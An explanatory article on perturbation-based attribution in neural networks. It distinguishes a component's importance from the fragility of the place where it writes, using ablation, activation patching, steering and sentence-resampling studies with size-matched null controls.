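# Separating importance from fragility in perturbation-based attribution

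## What perturbation methods measure

Perturbation-based attribution methods estimate which parts of a neural network, or of its input, are responsible for an output. An experimenter deliberately changes (perturbs) one part, runs the network again and scores that part by how much the output changes. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with gradient-based attribution, which estimates similar scores from derivatives without measuring the effect of an actual change. Perturbation has the advantage of being a real experiment, but it is hard to decide what the results show.

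Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that contains both attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence of image patches. They switched off one block at a time by replacing its output with that output's average over 256 reference images, then measured the classifier's accuracy on 50,000 test photographs. Switching off L2B4, an attention block, lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than switching off any other block. This drop may mean that L2B4 computes something the classifier needs.

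But Kousar and Zia also took the change that this replacement had made to the network's internal state, shuffled its entries so that it no longer had any relation to what the block computed, and added the shuffled version at the same place. The shuffled change was exactly as large as the original, and it lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points.

The 1.13-point effect may have occurred because the network lost a computation it relied on, or because any change of that size at that place would disrupt it. The figure is a raw effect, meaning the change in a chosen output measure before any control or correction, and it fits both explanations equally well. At two other blocks in the same network, L2B5 and L2B1, perturbations of about the same size relative to the network's state had effects of 0.58 and 0.08 points. Read as measures of importance, these figures would make L2B5 about seven times as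 important as L2B1, but most of the gap also appears when the change is meaningless.

This does not hold for every network. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, Kousar and Zia found real removals that did up to 4.2 points more damage than their shuffled counterparts. Engineers use scores of this kind to decide which components to cut from a network, so a score that mostly reflects location can lead them to cut the wrong ones.

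### The parts of a transformer

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as having two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions in the text, gathers information from them and writes it to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feedforward block, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

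Each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The model described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide at every token.

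The addition matters for everything that follows. If a block would have written the vector *x* into the stream and an experimenter makes it write *x′* instead, the stream changes by

Δ = *x′* − *x*,

and every later block reads the altered sum. Removing a component therefore always amounts to adding a vector, one with a definite length and direction that enters at a definite place. The removal would disturb the network to some extent even if the component had been doing nothing of interest. The additive form is also what let Kousar and Zia build their control, since they could shuffle Δ and leave its length alone.

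After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so only the differences between logits carry meaning. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Image classifiers of the transformer type work in much the same way, with patches of the image as tokens and a fixed list of classes (1,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs) in place of the vocabulary.

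One difference between logits has a name of its own. The logit margin is the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, write it as

*m*(*h*) = ℓ₁(*h*) − ℓ₂(*h*),

where *h* is the state of the residual stream and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logits of the two leading tokens. Under greedy decoding the model always emits the top token. When the margin is wide, a small push to the stream has little room to change the choice; when it is narrow, a small push in a suitable direction may be enough, and the model then continues from a different text.

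### Five kinds of perturbation

The oldest perturbation methods change the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and watched the classifier's output, to find out whether the network had located the object or was relying on the surroundings. This method, called occlusion, leaves the rest of the image and all of the network's weights unchanged. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the score of a patch as the drop *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the patch replaced). In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) also considered replacing a region with noise or blurring it, because they wanted changes that look like something a camera might produce. For text, an experimenter can delete a token and record how far the probability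 of the model's answer falls.

Ablation applies the same idea inside the network. The experimenter leaves the input unchanged and replaces one component's activation (the values it produces on that input) with a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as zeros or an average over many inputs. The choice of replacement affects the result. The weights stay fixed, but downstream components recompute their outputs from the altered activations. The experimenter then measures the damage to the network's output.

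An ablation removes everything a component carried, which is often more than the experimenter wants to test. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on this prompt encode not only the landmark but also that the sentence is English and states a fact about a place. Activation patching can isolate the landmark. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. Everything the two prompts share stays in place. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component had a part in processing the landmark. Patching in this direction tests whether the model needs the original activation. Patching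 in the other direction, from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, tests whether the intact activation is enough to restore the answer.

Steering adds a vector and replaces nothing. The vector is supposed to stand for some property, such as politeness or refusal, and often comes from the difference between a model's activations on two sets of prompts. Prompt and weights stay fixed, and the experimenter checks whether the generated text moves towards the property. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai used the same operation for a different purpose, to find out where a generated text is easy to derail. At a single generation step they replaced the state *h* with

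*h′* = *h* + ε‖*h*‖*v*,

where *v* is a direction of length one and ε sets the size of the push relative to the length of *h*. They varied ε from 0.001 up to 1, at which point the push is as long as the state itself, and recorded whether the text departed from the original within ten tokens. Written this way, the formula makes plain that a steering result depends on the size of the push and its point of entry as well as on the direction *v*.

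The last kind of perturbation changes the model's own output partway through. Reasoning models write a long chain of sentences before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how replacing one of these sentences affects the answer. They keep everything before the sentence fixed and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times with whatever it writes there instead. They count only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, since a paraphrase would reveal little, and compare the two distributions of final answers. Unlike an ablation, this method lets the model generate all the later reasoning anew. Bogdan and colleagues call the result counterfactual importance. In itself, though, it is the same sort of quantity as the 1.13 points for block L2B4. A large value may mean that the argument depended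 on the sentence, or that the reasoning could have gone several ways at that point and any change would have redirected it.

### Reading the output

All these methods need a number for how far the output moved, and several are in common use. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the top answer is right. The rank of the true class is its place in the ordering of logits, counted from 0 for a correct prediction. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The logit difference compares the right answer with one chosen wrong answer; an average difference of 3.5, which Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report for one language task, corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. The KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole distribution before the perturbation, *p*, with the whole distribution after it, *q*:

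D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero when nothing has changed and grows with any change, helpful or harmful.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same perturbation. Suppose a classifier assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 36 percent for cat, 32 for dog and 32 for fox. After a perturbation, the probabilities are 44, 46 and 10. Most of the probability that fox lost has gone to dog, so the top prediction changes from cat to dog even though cat's probability has risen.

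| Measure | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | cat (right) | dog (wrong) | worse |
| Rank of cat | 0 | 1 | worse |
| Logit difference, cat minus dog | +0.12 | −0.04 | slightly worse |
| Log-probability of cat | −1.02 | −0.82 | better |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.18 | changed, no direction |

When Kousar and Zia ablated the block L3B3 in MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three MambaVision models, accuracy fell but the average probability of the true class rose. The real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.19 points more than the shuffled change did, but the shuffled change did more damage to log-probability. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that L3B3 carries something particular, but would have had no reason to think so after recording only log-probability.

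Probabilities distort effects in another way, because they depend exponentially on the logits. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.16 percent to about 1.2 percent, and one of 14 percent to about 55 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same range, with the same contribution adding from 1 to 40 percentage points depending only on the starting point. The choice of metric can also change where an effect seems to be located. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP blocks in the language model GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, and computed a ratio for how strongly the effects favour the last token of the sentence's subject. The ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference.

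When measures conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and their contributions to the logit difference are also nearly additive. Accuracy doesn't change until an answer flips, so whether a contribution counts depends on the existing logit margin. But the logit difference has a flaw that bears on the ambiguity over L2B4. A model running on a corrupted prompt usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that breaks the model pushes its output towards an even spread, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and so improves the logit difference. Damage can therefore look like the recovery of a lost computation. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two answers separately and computing several measures, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

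No choice of measure removes the ambiguity between importance and fragility. A raw effect compares the perturbed run with the untouched run, which establishes only that the change did something. To tie the effect to the component, an experimenter must also know what unrelated changes would have done at the same place and moment, which depends on the network's fragility there and not on the component's importance. For a block's output, a shuffled change of equal size is a reasonable candidate for this comparison. The right candidate is much less obvious for a sentence of reasoning, or for a set of fifty attention heads that supposedly carry out a task together.

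## Importance and fragility as two separate quantities

Importance is the part of a raw effect that comes from losing what a component carried or computed. Fragility is the typical effect of perturbations unrelated to the component that enter at a given place in the network and at a given token, frame or time step. At block L2B4, the fragility estimated from shuffled changes is about 1.3 points, compared with a raw effect of 1.13.

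In symbols, let *M*(*h*) be the output measure as a function of the network's state *h* at some place and moment, and let Δ be the change to that state when an experimenter removes component *c*. The raw effect is

*E*(*c*) = *M*(*h* + Δ) − *M*(*h*).

The fragility for perturbations of length *r* is

*F*(*r*) = typical size of *M*(*h* + *η*) − *M*(*h*),

where *η* ranges over unrelated perturbations of that length. Nothing in the second formula concerns *c*, except that a fair comparison sets *r* equal to the length of Δ.

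Random pushes raise a logit difference about as often as they lower it, so their effects average close to zero even when each one is large. For such a measure, the "typical size" used for fragility has to be an average of magnitudes or a root mean square (the square root of the average squared effect). A plain average works for accuracy when unrelated changes spoil right answers more often than they fix wrong ones, as they did at L2B4.

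Nobody can observe importance directly, because every removal also disturbs the network. Kousar and Zia estimate it with the content effect, which is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from a size-matched null, such as their shuffled change. The subtraction assumes that the two sources of damage are additive, which need not hold when effects are large. The definition also covers only the loss of information (deletion). If the replacement value adds false information that later layers use (spoofing), the extra damage does not reflect importance.

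Specificity is the degree to which an effect is limited to the component, task or decision that a claim names. If removing an attention head ruins a model's arithmetic and grammar as much as its answers about landmarks, the head may be important, but it is not specific to landmarks. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) measures specificity to a variable as the effect of intervening on that variable minus the effect of a matched intervention that carries no information about it.

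Nielsen and colleagues note that the literature uses attribution, importance, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish the meanings of "importance" by what would have to be true for a feature to have none. The feature might be statistically unrelated to the outcome, add nothing to the best achievable predictions, or have no effect on the output of one particular trained function. If two features always carry the same information, either one can be dropped without worsening the best achievable predictions, but a given network may rely entirely on one of them. Here, importance is a property of a fixed, trained network under a particular intervention.

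### The first-order approximation

For a small perturbation, the output changes almost linearly:

*M*(*h* + Δ) − *M*(*h*) ≈ *g* · Δ = ‖*g*‖ ‖Δ‖ cos *θ*.

Here *g* is the gradient of *M* at *h*, which lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the state, and *θ* is the angle between *g* and Δ.

The gradient norm ‖*g*‖ depends on where and when the perturbation is applied, but not on which perturbation the experimenter chooses. The size ‖Δ‖ depends on the intervention, so replacing an output with zeros usually gives a different size from replacing it with an average. In an ablation, the size also reflects how much the component had written, which a size-matched comparison deliberately controls for. Only the cosine describes how the component's contribution lines up with the output.

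The cosine of a random direction is easy to work out. In *d* dimensions, the squared cosines between *g* and any *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/*d*, and the root-mean-square cosine is 1/√*d*. To first order, then,

fragility ≈ ‖*g*‖ *r* / √*d*, and raw effect / fragility ≈ √*d* · |cos *θ*|.

Gradient norm and perturbation size both cancel in the ratio, which leaves the alignment.

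Experiments can vary these factors separately. Kousar and Zia compared the response at different places in MambaVision and found that, per unit of perturbation, accuracy fell several times more at attention positions than at Mamba positions. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai varied the direction of the perturbation while keeping its size and token position fixed. They pushed the state along the gradient of the logit margin, once to shrink the margin and once to widen it. The text departed from the original within ten tokens in 43.3 percent of the 360 trials that shrank the margin and in 2.5 percent of those that widened it.

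Perfect alignment is rare in practice. In the main experiment, which used random directions and differences between prompts, the perturbations that changed the text had a median alignment of only 0.0138 with the margin-shrinking direction. A random direction in a stream several thousand dimensions wide typically has a cosine of about this size. Alignment alone weakly predicted whether the text would change (rank correlation 0.173), and a score that also included the perturbation's size and the margin did better (0.311).

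### A worked example with two moments

In this example, removing a component changes a state of 100 numbers by a vector of length 1. The output measure is the drop in the logit margin. The component acts at two moments, A and B, and the margin before removal is 0.5 at both.

| | Moment A | Moment B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 10 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Raw effect of the removal | 1.0 | 0.8 |
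| Root-mean-square effect of a random direction | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Raw effect divided by random effect | 1 | 8 |
| Probability that a random change flips the choice | about 0.31 | below one in a million |

By raw effect, the component matters more at A (1.0) than at B (0.8). But a random vector of the same length typically moves the margin by 1.0 at A and 0.1 at B, so the component's effect equals the typical random effect at A and is eight times as large at B. Subtracting the random effect instead of dividing by it also ranks B above A, with differences of 0.7 and 0.

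The last row follows from the distribution of random effects, which is close to normal in 100 dimensions. The choice flips if the margin falls by more than 0.5. At A this is half a standard deviation, which a normal variable exceeds on one side with probability 0.31, and at B it is five standard deviations. Removing the component itself flips the choice at both moments, since 1.0 and 0.8 both exceed 0.5. A study that recorded only whether the answer changed would give A and B the same score.

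A component may contribute even if its effect on a single input is at chance level. A random direction has a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude at each input, but the sign varies, so the average over 100 independent inputs shrinks to about 0.01. If a component kept a cosine of +0.1 on all 100, its average would be ten standard errors from zero. More inputs could therefore provide the evidence that moment A lacks.

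### Where the approximation fails

Researchers use the first-order formula directly in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each component from gradients instead of carrying out each patch. Its errors therefore show where the formula breaks down. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect as

*g* · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ + a remainder,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling a perturbation doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so large perturbations are the first source of trouble. Zhang and Wang compared estimates with real patches for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, ran from 7 percent for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 69 percent for Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by real patching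 and 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

Adding the second-order term usually helped, but in one task with Pythia-410M the perturbations were so large that the term raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. Splitting the patch into five small steps reduced the error to 18 percent. A researcher cannot detect the problem by inspecting the component, because the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own and the two were almost uncorrelated.

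The errors can be concentrated in a few components or pervasive. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error on GPT-2. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects for the robot-control model π0.5 (*r* = 0.089).

Saturation causes a different failure. Nielsen and colleagues give the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At *x* = 2 the function equals 1 and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no effect for any perturbation, but setting *x* to 0 lowers the function to 0. Raskutti and colleagues make the general point that a zero derivative at one input does not imply that the function ignores the feature. Attention weights saturate too. According to *Whose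 Effect Is It?* (2026), an attention weight *α* close to zero becomes large only after the underlying score has changed by about log(1/*α*), or roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001. Where a function saturates, fragility can be negligible for small perturbations and considerable for large ones, so an experimenter has to measure it at the size of the real perturbation.

The formula fails for discrete choices. Eftekharizadeh points out that under greedy decoding, an intervention that never changes the top token leaves the text identical, so its effect is exactly zero. Once an intervention is strong enough to change the top token, the text changes abruptly. The formula still applies to the logit margin, and it predicts that the choice flips once the margin falls to zero. The shortest push that achieves this has length *m*/‖*g*‖, which is 0.05 at moment A and 0.5 at moment B, although the margin is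 the same. This is why Shimao and Khern-am-nuai treat a narrow margin as a warning sign and not as a calibrated distance to the point where the choice changes.

The definition of fragility doesn't depend on any of this. An experimenter can apply unrelated perturbations and measure what happens, with no gradient involved.

### From a large effect to a claim about a component

The usual inference from a perturbation experiment runs as follows:

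1. Perturbing *c* changed this output a lot.
2. The perturbation altered only what *c* contributed at that place and moment.
3. An unrelated perturbation of the same size, at the same place and moment, would have changed the output much less. **(Fragility defeats this premise.)**
4. So the output changed because the network lost what *c* carried or computed.
5. A component matters for an output if losing what it carried or computed changes that output a lot.
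6. So *c* matters for this output.

An argument can easily go from step 1 to step 4 without stating the premise about unrelated perturbations. That premise is false at L2B4 but true in parts of DeiT-Small. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tests it for directions that represent concepts inside language models, by removing ten random directions for each concept direction. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between concepts at about 2,550 times the median rate for a random one. Part of that ratio is due to geometry, since a random direction usually holds only about 1/√*d* of the state's length, so removing it changes the state very little. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing any direction would have a similar effect.

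A serious objection to discounting fragility is that if the output depends heavily on what the network writes at some point, then that point is important, and so is the component that writes there. Without the component, the model would have chosen differently at moment A, no matter how many random vectors would have had the same effect. Research on reasoning models supports this objection. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes "forking tokens", such as the choice between "2024" and "2023" in a financial comparison, as decision points that shape the rest of the reasoning and its outcome. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) cites several studies in which token choices at critical or uncertain positions altered later reasoning and final answers.

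All of this can be true, but it is a claim about the place where *c* writes, and it would hold equally for any other component that wrote there, and for noise. Someone who says that *c* matters because of what it computes needs a reason to single out *c*, and the sensitivity of the place isn't one. The distinction makes no difference to an engineer who switches off L2B4 and changes nothing else, since the loss of accuracy is the same whatever the cause. It matters when the engineer can choose a better replacement value or retrain the remaining blocks, because damage from the disturbance alone may then be avoidable in a way that the loss of a needed computation is not.

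Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive and permissive causes. A protein is a permissive cause if its presence triggers the growth of an entire body part without determining the part's form. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, connects this distinction to how finely a cause controls its effect, rather than acting like a switch.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain areas. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) call an area instructive if it supplies information that a task uses. They call it permissive if it supplies none but the animal still needs it in the short term, for instance because it only keeps another area active. Briefly silencing either kind impairs behaviour. To tell the two apart, they silenced the primary visual cortex of 13 mice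 on a third of trials, and the mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns. They then silenced it throughout each session for six days, and on average the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. When occasional silencing resumed, the deficit came back. The mice should by then have been able to do without a permissive area, so the returning deficit favours an instructive role. A network with fixed weights can't adapt in this way, so the evidence there has to come from unrelated perturbations.

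### Three things that resemble fragility

Robustness to attack depends on the worst direction of perturbation, whereas fragility depends on typical directions. An attacker aligns every coordinate of a perturbation with the gradient so that the coordinates' effects add up, but the effects of random noise mostly cancel, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) explains. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that, for a linear classifier with *d* input dimensions, a random perturbation must be about √*d* times as long as the worst-case one to change the answer. Roughly the same holds for curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √*d* is about 388. A network can therefore be easy to attack but hardly fragile. Moment B is a mild case, in which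 a worst-case push of length 0.5 closes the margin but random pushes twice as long almost never do.

The saliency literature uses "sensitivity" for the instability of an explanation. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation *φ* when the input moves by at most *r*:

SENS(*φ*, *f*, *x*, *r*) = sup over ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r* of ‖*φ*(*f*, *y*) − *φ*(*f*, *x*)‖.

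Fragility here measures change in the attribution map, not in the network's output. An explanation method that returned the same map for every input would have zero fragility but be useless. Small changes to the input of a steep linear function change its output a great deal, while its gradient, and therefore its saliency map, stays the same everywhere. Conversely, Nielsen and colleagues describe attacks that alter the attribution map but leave the prediction intact.

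Out-of-distribution damage occurs because a perturbation is unnatural. Blacking out pixels creates sharp edges unlike those in the training data, and these can lower accuracy even if the hidden pixels were irrelevant. A different replacement might avoid this damage, but at a fragile moment even an ordinary activation from another real input may change the answer. A single measurement can include both effects. Kousar and Zia note that shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, so a shuffled perturbation may cause some out-of-distribution damage and make a place look more fragile than it is.

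### Four claims of different strength

Eftekharizadeh studied models that had followed a hint towards a wrong answer and then explained their choice. The question was whether the computation behind the explanation draws on the hint. Four claims about such a piece of information are easy to run together, and none of the first three implies the next:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What may still be the case |
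|---|---|---|
| Present | A simple decoder can read the information from the activations | No later computation uses it |
| Attributed | A few components account for most of an effect | Those components matter for producing any fluent text |
| Perturbable | Changing the activations at some site moves the output | Any foreign activation moves it as much |
| Causally used | The output depends on the particular content, beyond what matched unrelated changes do | Other routes carry the same information |

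Fragility separates the third claim from the fourth. In one of Eftekharizadeh's tests, copying in activations from a run with the original hint changed the output measure by 0.194, and copying in activations from a run with a different hint changed it by 0.189. The site was clearly sensitive to perturbation, but almost none of the effect depended on which hint was used in the run that supplied the activations.

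Under Eftekharizadeh's rule for reading such results, beating a matched control is necessary but not sufficient for claiming causal use, because the real and control interventions may still differ in the size of the change they make. Failing to beat the control means only that the experiment has not established causal use at that site, with that intervention and output measure. The information may still affect the output through a component or direction that the experimenter did not perturb.

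## Steps in text generation at which almost any change alters the output

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the tokens after it. One changed token may therefore redirect the rest of the text, and fragility can differ between two tokens of the same sentence, as it did between moments A and B in the worked example. This makes it harder to establish that a particular step of a model's reasoning decided the answer.

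### Tokens with a narrow margin

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai measured how much this varies from token to token. They had a committee of five Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents debate three designs for universal health coverage over 20 rounds. Each agent's message and stated preferences went into a transcript that the next agent read. Under greedy decoding, the same starting point should always give the same transcript, and they checked this before counting any result. All 1,280 runs with a push of size zero reproduced the original tokens exactly, so the setup itself did not change the text.

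One experiment tested four of the first ten tokens in each of five turns: the two with the narrowest logit margins, one with a median margin and the one with the widest. Each run added a single vector to the residual stream at one of these tokens, at a late layer, scaled to the norm of the state. The vectors were random, differences between the model's states under reworded prompts, or orthogonal to these. None of them represented a component under test, so the share of runs in which the text changed directly estimates fragility.

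The text diverged from the original within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 runs at narrow margins and in none of 2,560 at wide ones. Excluding the one eighth of runs with a push of size zero raises the narrow-margin rate from 11.8 to 13.5 percent. At narrow margins, the text changed in 52 percent of runs when the push was as long as the state, in 20 percent when it was 0.3 times as long, and in about 4 percent at the smaller sizes. A small push in an arbitrary direction usually left even a fragile token unchanged. As noted earlier, pushes aimed at shrinking the margin changed the text far more often.

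Wide-margin tokens are often punctuation or fixed formatting, which might have explained the contrast. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai therefore repeated the test on content words, and also varied the scenario, the agents' names and the model.

| Test | Text changed, narrow margin | Text changed, wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) | 0 of 2,560 |
| Content words only | 136 of 1,260 (10.8%) | 0 of 1,260 |
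| Five other policy scenarios | 542 of 3,640 (14.9%) | 3 of 1,820 (0.16%) |
| Neutral agent labels | 56 of 1,092 (5.1%) | 3 of 1,092 (0.27%) |
| Smaller model (3 billion parameters) | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | 0 of 154 |

In the other scenarios, the output changed at three steps with a wide margin, all in a single turn and under the largest push. A wide margin therefore makes a change very unlikely but not impossible.

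Changing a token can alter the wording that follows without altering the decision, so whether the token counts as fragile can depend on which of the two is measured. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let the committee finish its debate after 15 of the narrow-margin changes. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and three of those four ended with a different final decision. All 16 continuations without a push reproduced the original debate to the end.

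They chose those 15 cases because the text had already changed, so the result of three in 15 does not show how often a disturbance would change a decision in practice. The thousands of runs in the main experiment come from only five turns, so they are far from independent. The tests of gradient directions and later effects used one model, one scenario and one layer. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did not run a single agent for comparison, so they do not claim that committees amplify small changes.

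Comparing effects across tokens can make attribution misleading. If a researcher ablates the same attention head at every token and records where the text changes, the resulting map will partly show where the model's top candidates were nearly tied. Ablating a different head might produce much the same map.

### Uncertain tokens are easier to steer

The same problem affects steering. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) estimated how open the final answer was at each token of a solution by substituting alternative tokens, letting the model finish many times and recording the answers. They built a steering vector for one answer by taking the average activation in runs that reached it and subtracting the average in runs that ended elsewhere. From each token, they generated ten continuations, adding the vector at every step. They measured success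 as the share of continuations that reached the intended answer minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

In one word problem about the profit on a book, steering Llama-3.2 3B towards the correct answer, "3% profit", worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss". Success then fell almost to zero. Across the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated with the probability that the unsteered model would reach the intended answer (0.57 on logarithmic scales). The correlation averaged 0.64 over four questions.

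These four questions are a small sample, and a favourable one, because Zur and colleagues chose questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten runs. A vector added from a late token also has fewer steps left in which to act, which could explain some of the decline. And since they compared steered runs with unsteered ones, not with runs steered by an unrelated vector, success at an uncertain token may be due partly to the model's uncertainty there as well as to the vector's meaning. A vector that works early in a solution and fails later has not necessarily changed its meaning.

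### Noise when a continuation is replayed

Some perturbations happen without anyone intending them. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, studied their effect on token credit, an estimate of how much one token contributed to a right answer. The method cuts a solution just before the token, lets the model finish *K* times with the original token *a* and *K* times with the leading alternative *a′*, and subtracts the success rates:

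credit = (1/*K*) Σₖ *R*(*a*, *c*ₖ) − (1/*K*) Σₖ *R*(*a′*, *c′*ₖ).

Here *c*ₖ and *c′*ₖ are the continuations, and *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

To return to the chosen token, researchers usually feed the text up to that point back to the model as a new prompt. The resulting state may differ slightly from the original because computers round their results. Rounding makes the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and this order depends on how the software divides and batches the work.

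Matteson compared three passes over the same tokens. The first resumed from the internal state saved while the model wrote the original text. The second, a replica, sent the same requests again. The third cleared the saved state and fed the text to the model again. All three used the same random seeds, so any disagreement had to come from the computation. The test covered three models in six configurations on grade-school mathematics, and included only tokens where the log-probabilities of the top two candidates differed by less than 1.

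Whether a token's credit was positive, zero or negative differed between the two identical passes for 9 to 23 percent of the tokens with nonzero credit in at least one pass. Re-feeding the text raised this rate by 14 to 28 percentage points. In the main configuration, the rate was 15.1 percent between identical passes and 33.8 percent after re-feeding.

For some purposes, the disagreement is less serious than these rates suggest. With *K* = 4, a change in one continuation's answer moves the credit by 0.25, and a move from 0 to 0.25 counts as disagreement. The credit switched between positive and negative for at most 6.2 percent of tokens. The errors also averaged close to zero, so a mean over many tokens is fairly reliable.

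The selection of individual tokens varied between passes. Matteson counted a token as "critical" if its credit was at least 0.5 in magnitude, and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 between the original and re-fed selections, and from 0.63 to 0.96 between replicas. With software that fixes the order of arithmetic operations, all three passes gave identical results on 395 tokens, which confirms that rounding caused the differences.

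Rounding errors are unrelated to the content of the token under study, so this disagreement is fragility in response to about the smallest perturbation a computer can make. Not all of it comes from the chosen token, because a continuation contains many other tokens chosen by narrow margins, and rounding can change any of them. Matteson tested no wide-margin tokens for comparison, and within the tested range the size of the gap made almost no difference. Matteson also ran the re-fed pass only once, so its repeatability is unknown. Still, a replica pass takes only one more batch of requests, and without one a researcher cannot tell a small credit from noise.

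### Scoring sentences by resampling

The sentence-replacement method of Bogdan and colleagues reduces such noise by using 100 continuations on each side. Let *A* be the final answer when the model has written sentence *S*ᵢ, and *A′* the answer when it has written a replacement *T*ᵢ. Then

importance(*S*ᵢ) = D[ *p*(*A′* | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*A* | *S*ᵢ) ],

where D is the KL divergence and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". To apply this filter, they turn each sentence into a vector with a separate language model and compare directions. Two sentences count as different if their cosine is below 0.8, the median in their data. Where the context dictates almost exactly what comes next, few replacements pass, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

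"Thought Anchors" scored the sentences in 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems by their effect on the final answer. The solutions came from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and turned back, scored higher than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, gave the highest scores to calculations instead. These results are compatible, because a calculation may produce the answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain. In one solution, the model had to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666 and was heading for the wrong answer, 20. The thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply.

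A model can also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call the number of times they must resample before an idea stays away its resilience. Their "counterfactual++" importance then uses only continuations from which the idea is entirely absent:

importance⁺⁺(*S*ᵢ) = D[ *p*(*A′* | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *S*ᵢ) ].

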